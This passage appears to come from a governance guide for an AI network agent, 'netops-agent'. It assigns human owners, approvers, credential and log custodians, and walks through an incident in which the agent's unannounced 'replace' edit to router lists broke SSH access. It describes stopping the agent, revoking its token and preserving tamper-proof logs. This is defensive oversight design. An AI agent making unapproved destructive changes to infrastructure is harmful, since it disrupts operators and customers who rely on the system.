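Alice's employer could settle most of these questions before netops-agent makes its first change by assigning each duty to an individual. If a duty belongs to a team, it can easily happen that no one takes responsibility for it. Each person needs the power to carry out the duty and a deputy with the same power for nights and holidays. Suppose the company chooses Carla, Ben, Dinesh from the team that manages accounts, and Eva from internal audit.

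| Role | Before the first change | During an incident | Limit on the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner: Carla | Lists the jobs the agent may do, tests the broker against bad edits and records the model version | Stops the agent and explains how it and the broker behaved | Can't extend the agent's access or delete its logs |
| Approver: Ben | Agrees which changes need his approval and what he must see | Explains what he approved | Can't approve his own requests or an edit he hasn't seen |
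| Credential custodian: Dinesh | Issues the agent's identity, sets token limits and removes other routes to the routers | Revokes the agent's access, and the broker's if necessary | Grants new access only when Carla and Ben both agree |
| Log custodian: Eva | Checks that records from every system share a run number and reach storage the agent can't alter | Preserves the records and gives investigators access | Doesn't report to Carla |

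Alice has no permanent role in the table, but each time she starts a job, she has to describe the change accurately and say what must stay the same, such as the line that blocks the infected machine. Her manager shouldn't hold her responsible for an edit that the system never showed her.

Here is how the company could use these roles in the failure case:

1. **09:00:20.** The SSH test fails. The checking program alerts Carla and blocks any further work on edge-2.
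2. **09:02.** Carla stops netops-agent. Dinesh revokes its token but leaves the broker's router account alone until edge-1 has restored the old list, in case engineers need the account for repairs.
3. **09:05.** Eva preserves the records from all the systems, including the full text that the model had read.
4. **09:10:20.** The checks show that edge-1 has its old list and accepts SSH again. Alice tells the partner that the change will be late.
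5. **The same day.** Carla's team finds that the broker ignored the operation. Ben explains that he had approved a ticket without an edit attached, and the company changes the procedure so that he sees the edit first.
6. **The following week.** The employer compensates its customers under their contracts and asks the vendor to contribute, because the agent's tool had allowed a "replace" without a warning.

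The company also needs a written rule on discipline, which is easier to agree on before anybody is angry. It could discipline people only for conduct such as giving an agent a personal key, approving edits unread or hiding a known fault. If the agent did something unexpected within its approved limits, the company would repair the fault and review those limits. Ben also needs enough time to check the edits, because if the company gives him 200 in an afternoon, it has caused the problem for which it might later discipline him.

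The employer can also ask for terms in the purchase contract that require the vendor to announce changes to the model in advance, keep the old version available for an investigation, hand over its logs within a fixed time and accept a higher limit on liability for changes that the ticket didn't authorise. A small customer may not get all of these terms, in which case it should give the agent less access, because it will bear most of the cost of a mistake.

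Role assignments go out of date when people change jobs. Dinesh could set the agent's identity to expire every 90 days unless Carla confirms that she still owns it and that the other three people are still in their roles. If Carla leaves and nobody takes over, netops-agent loses its access to edge-1.
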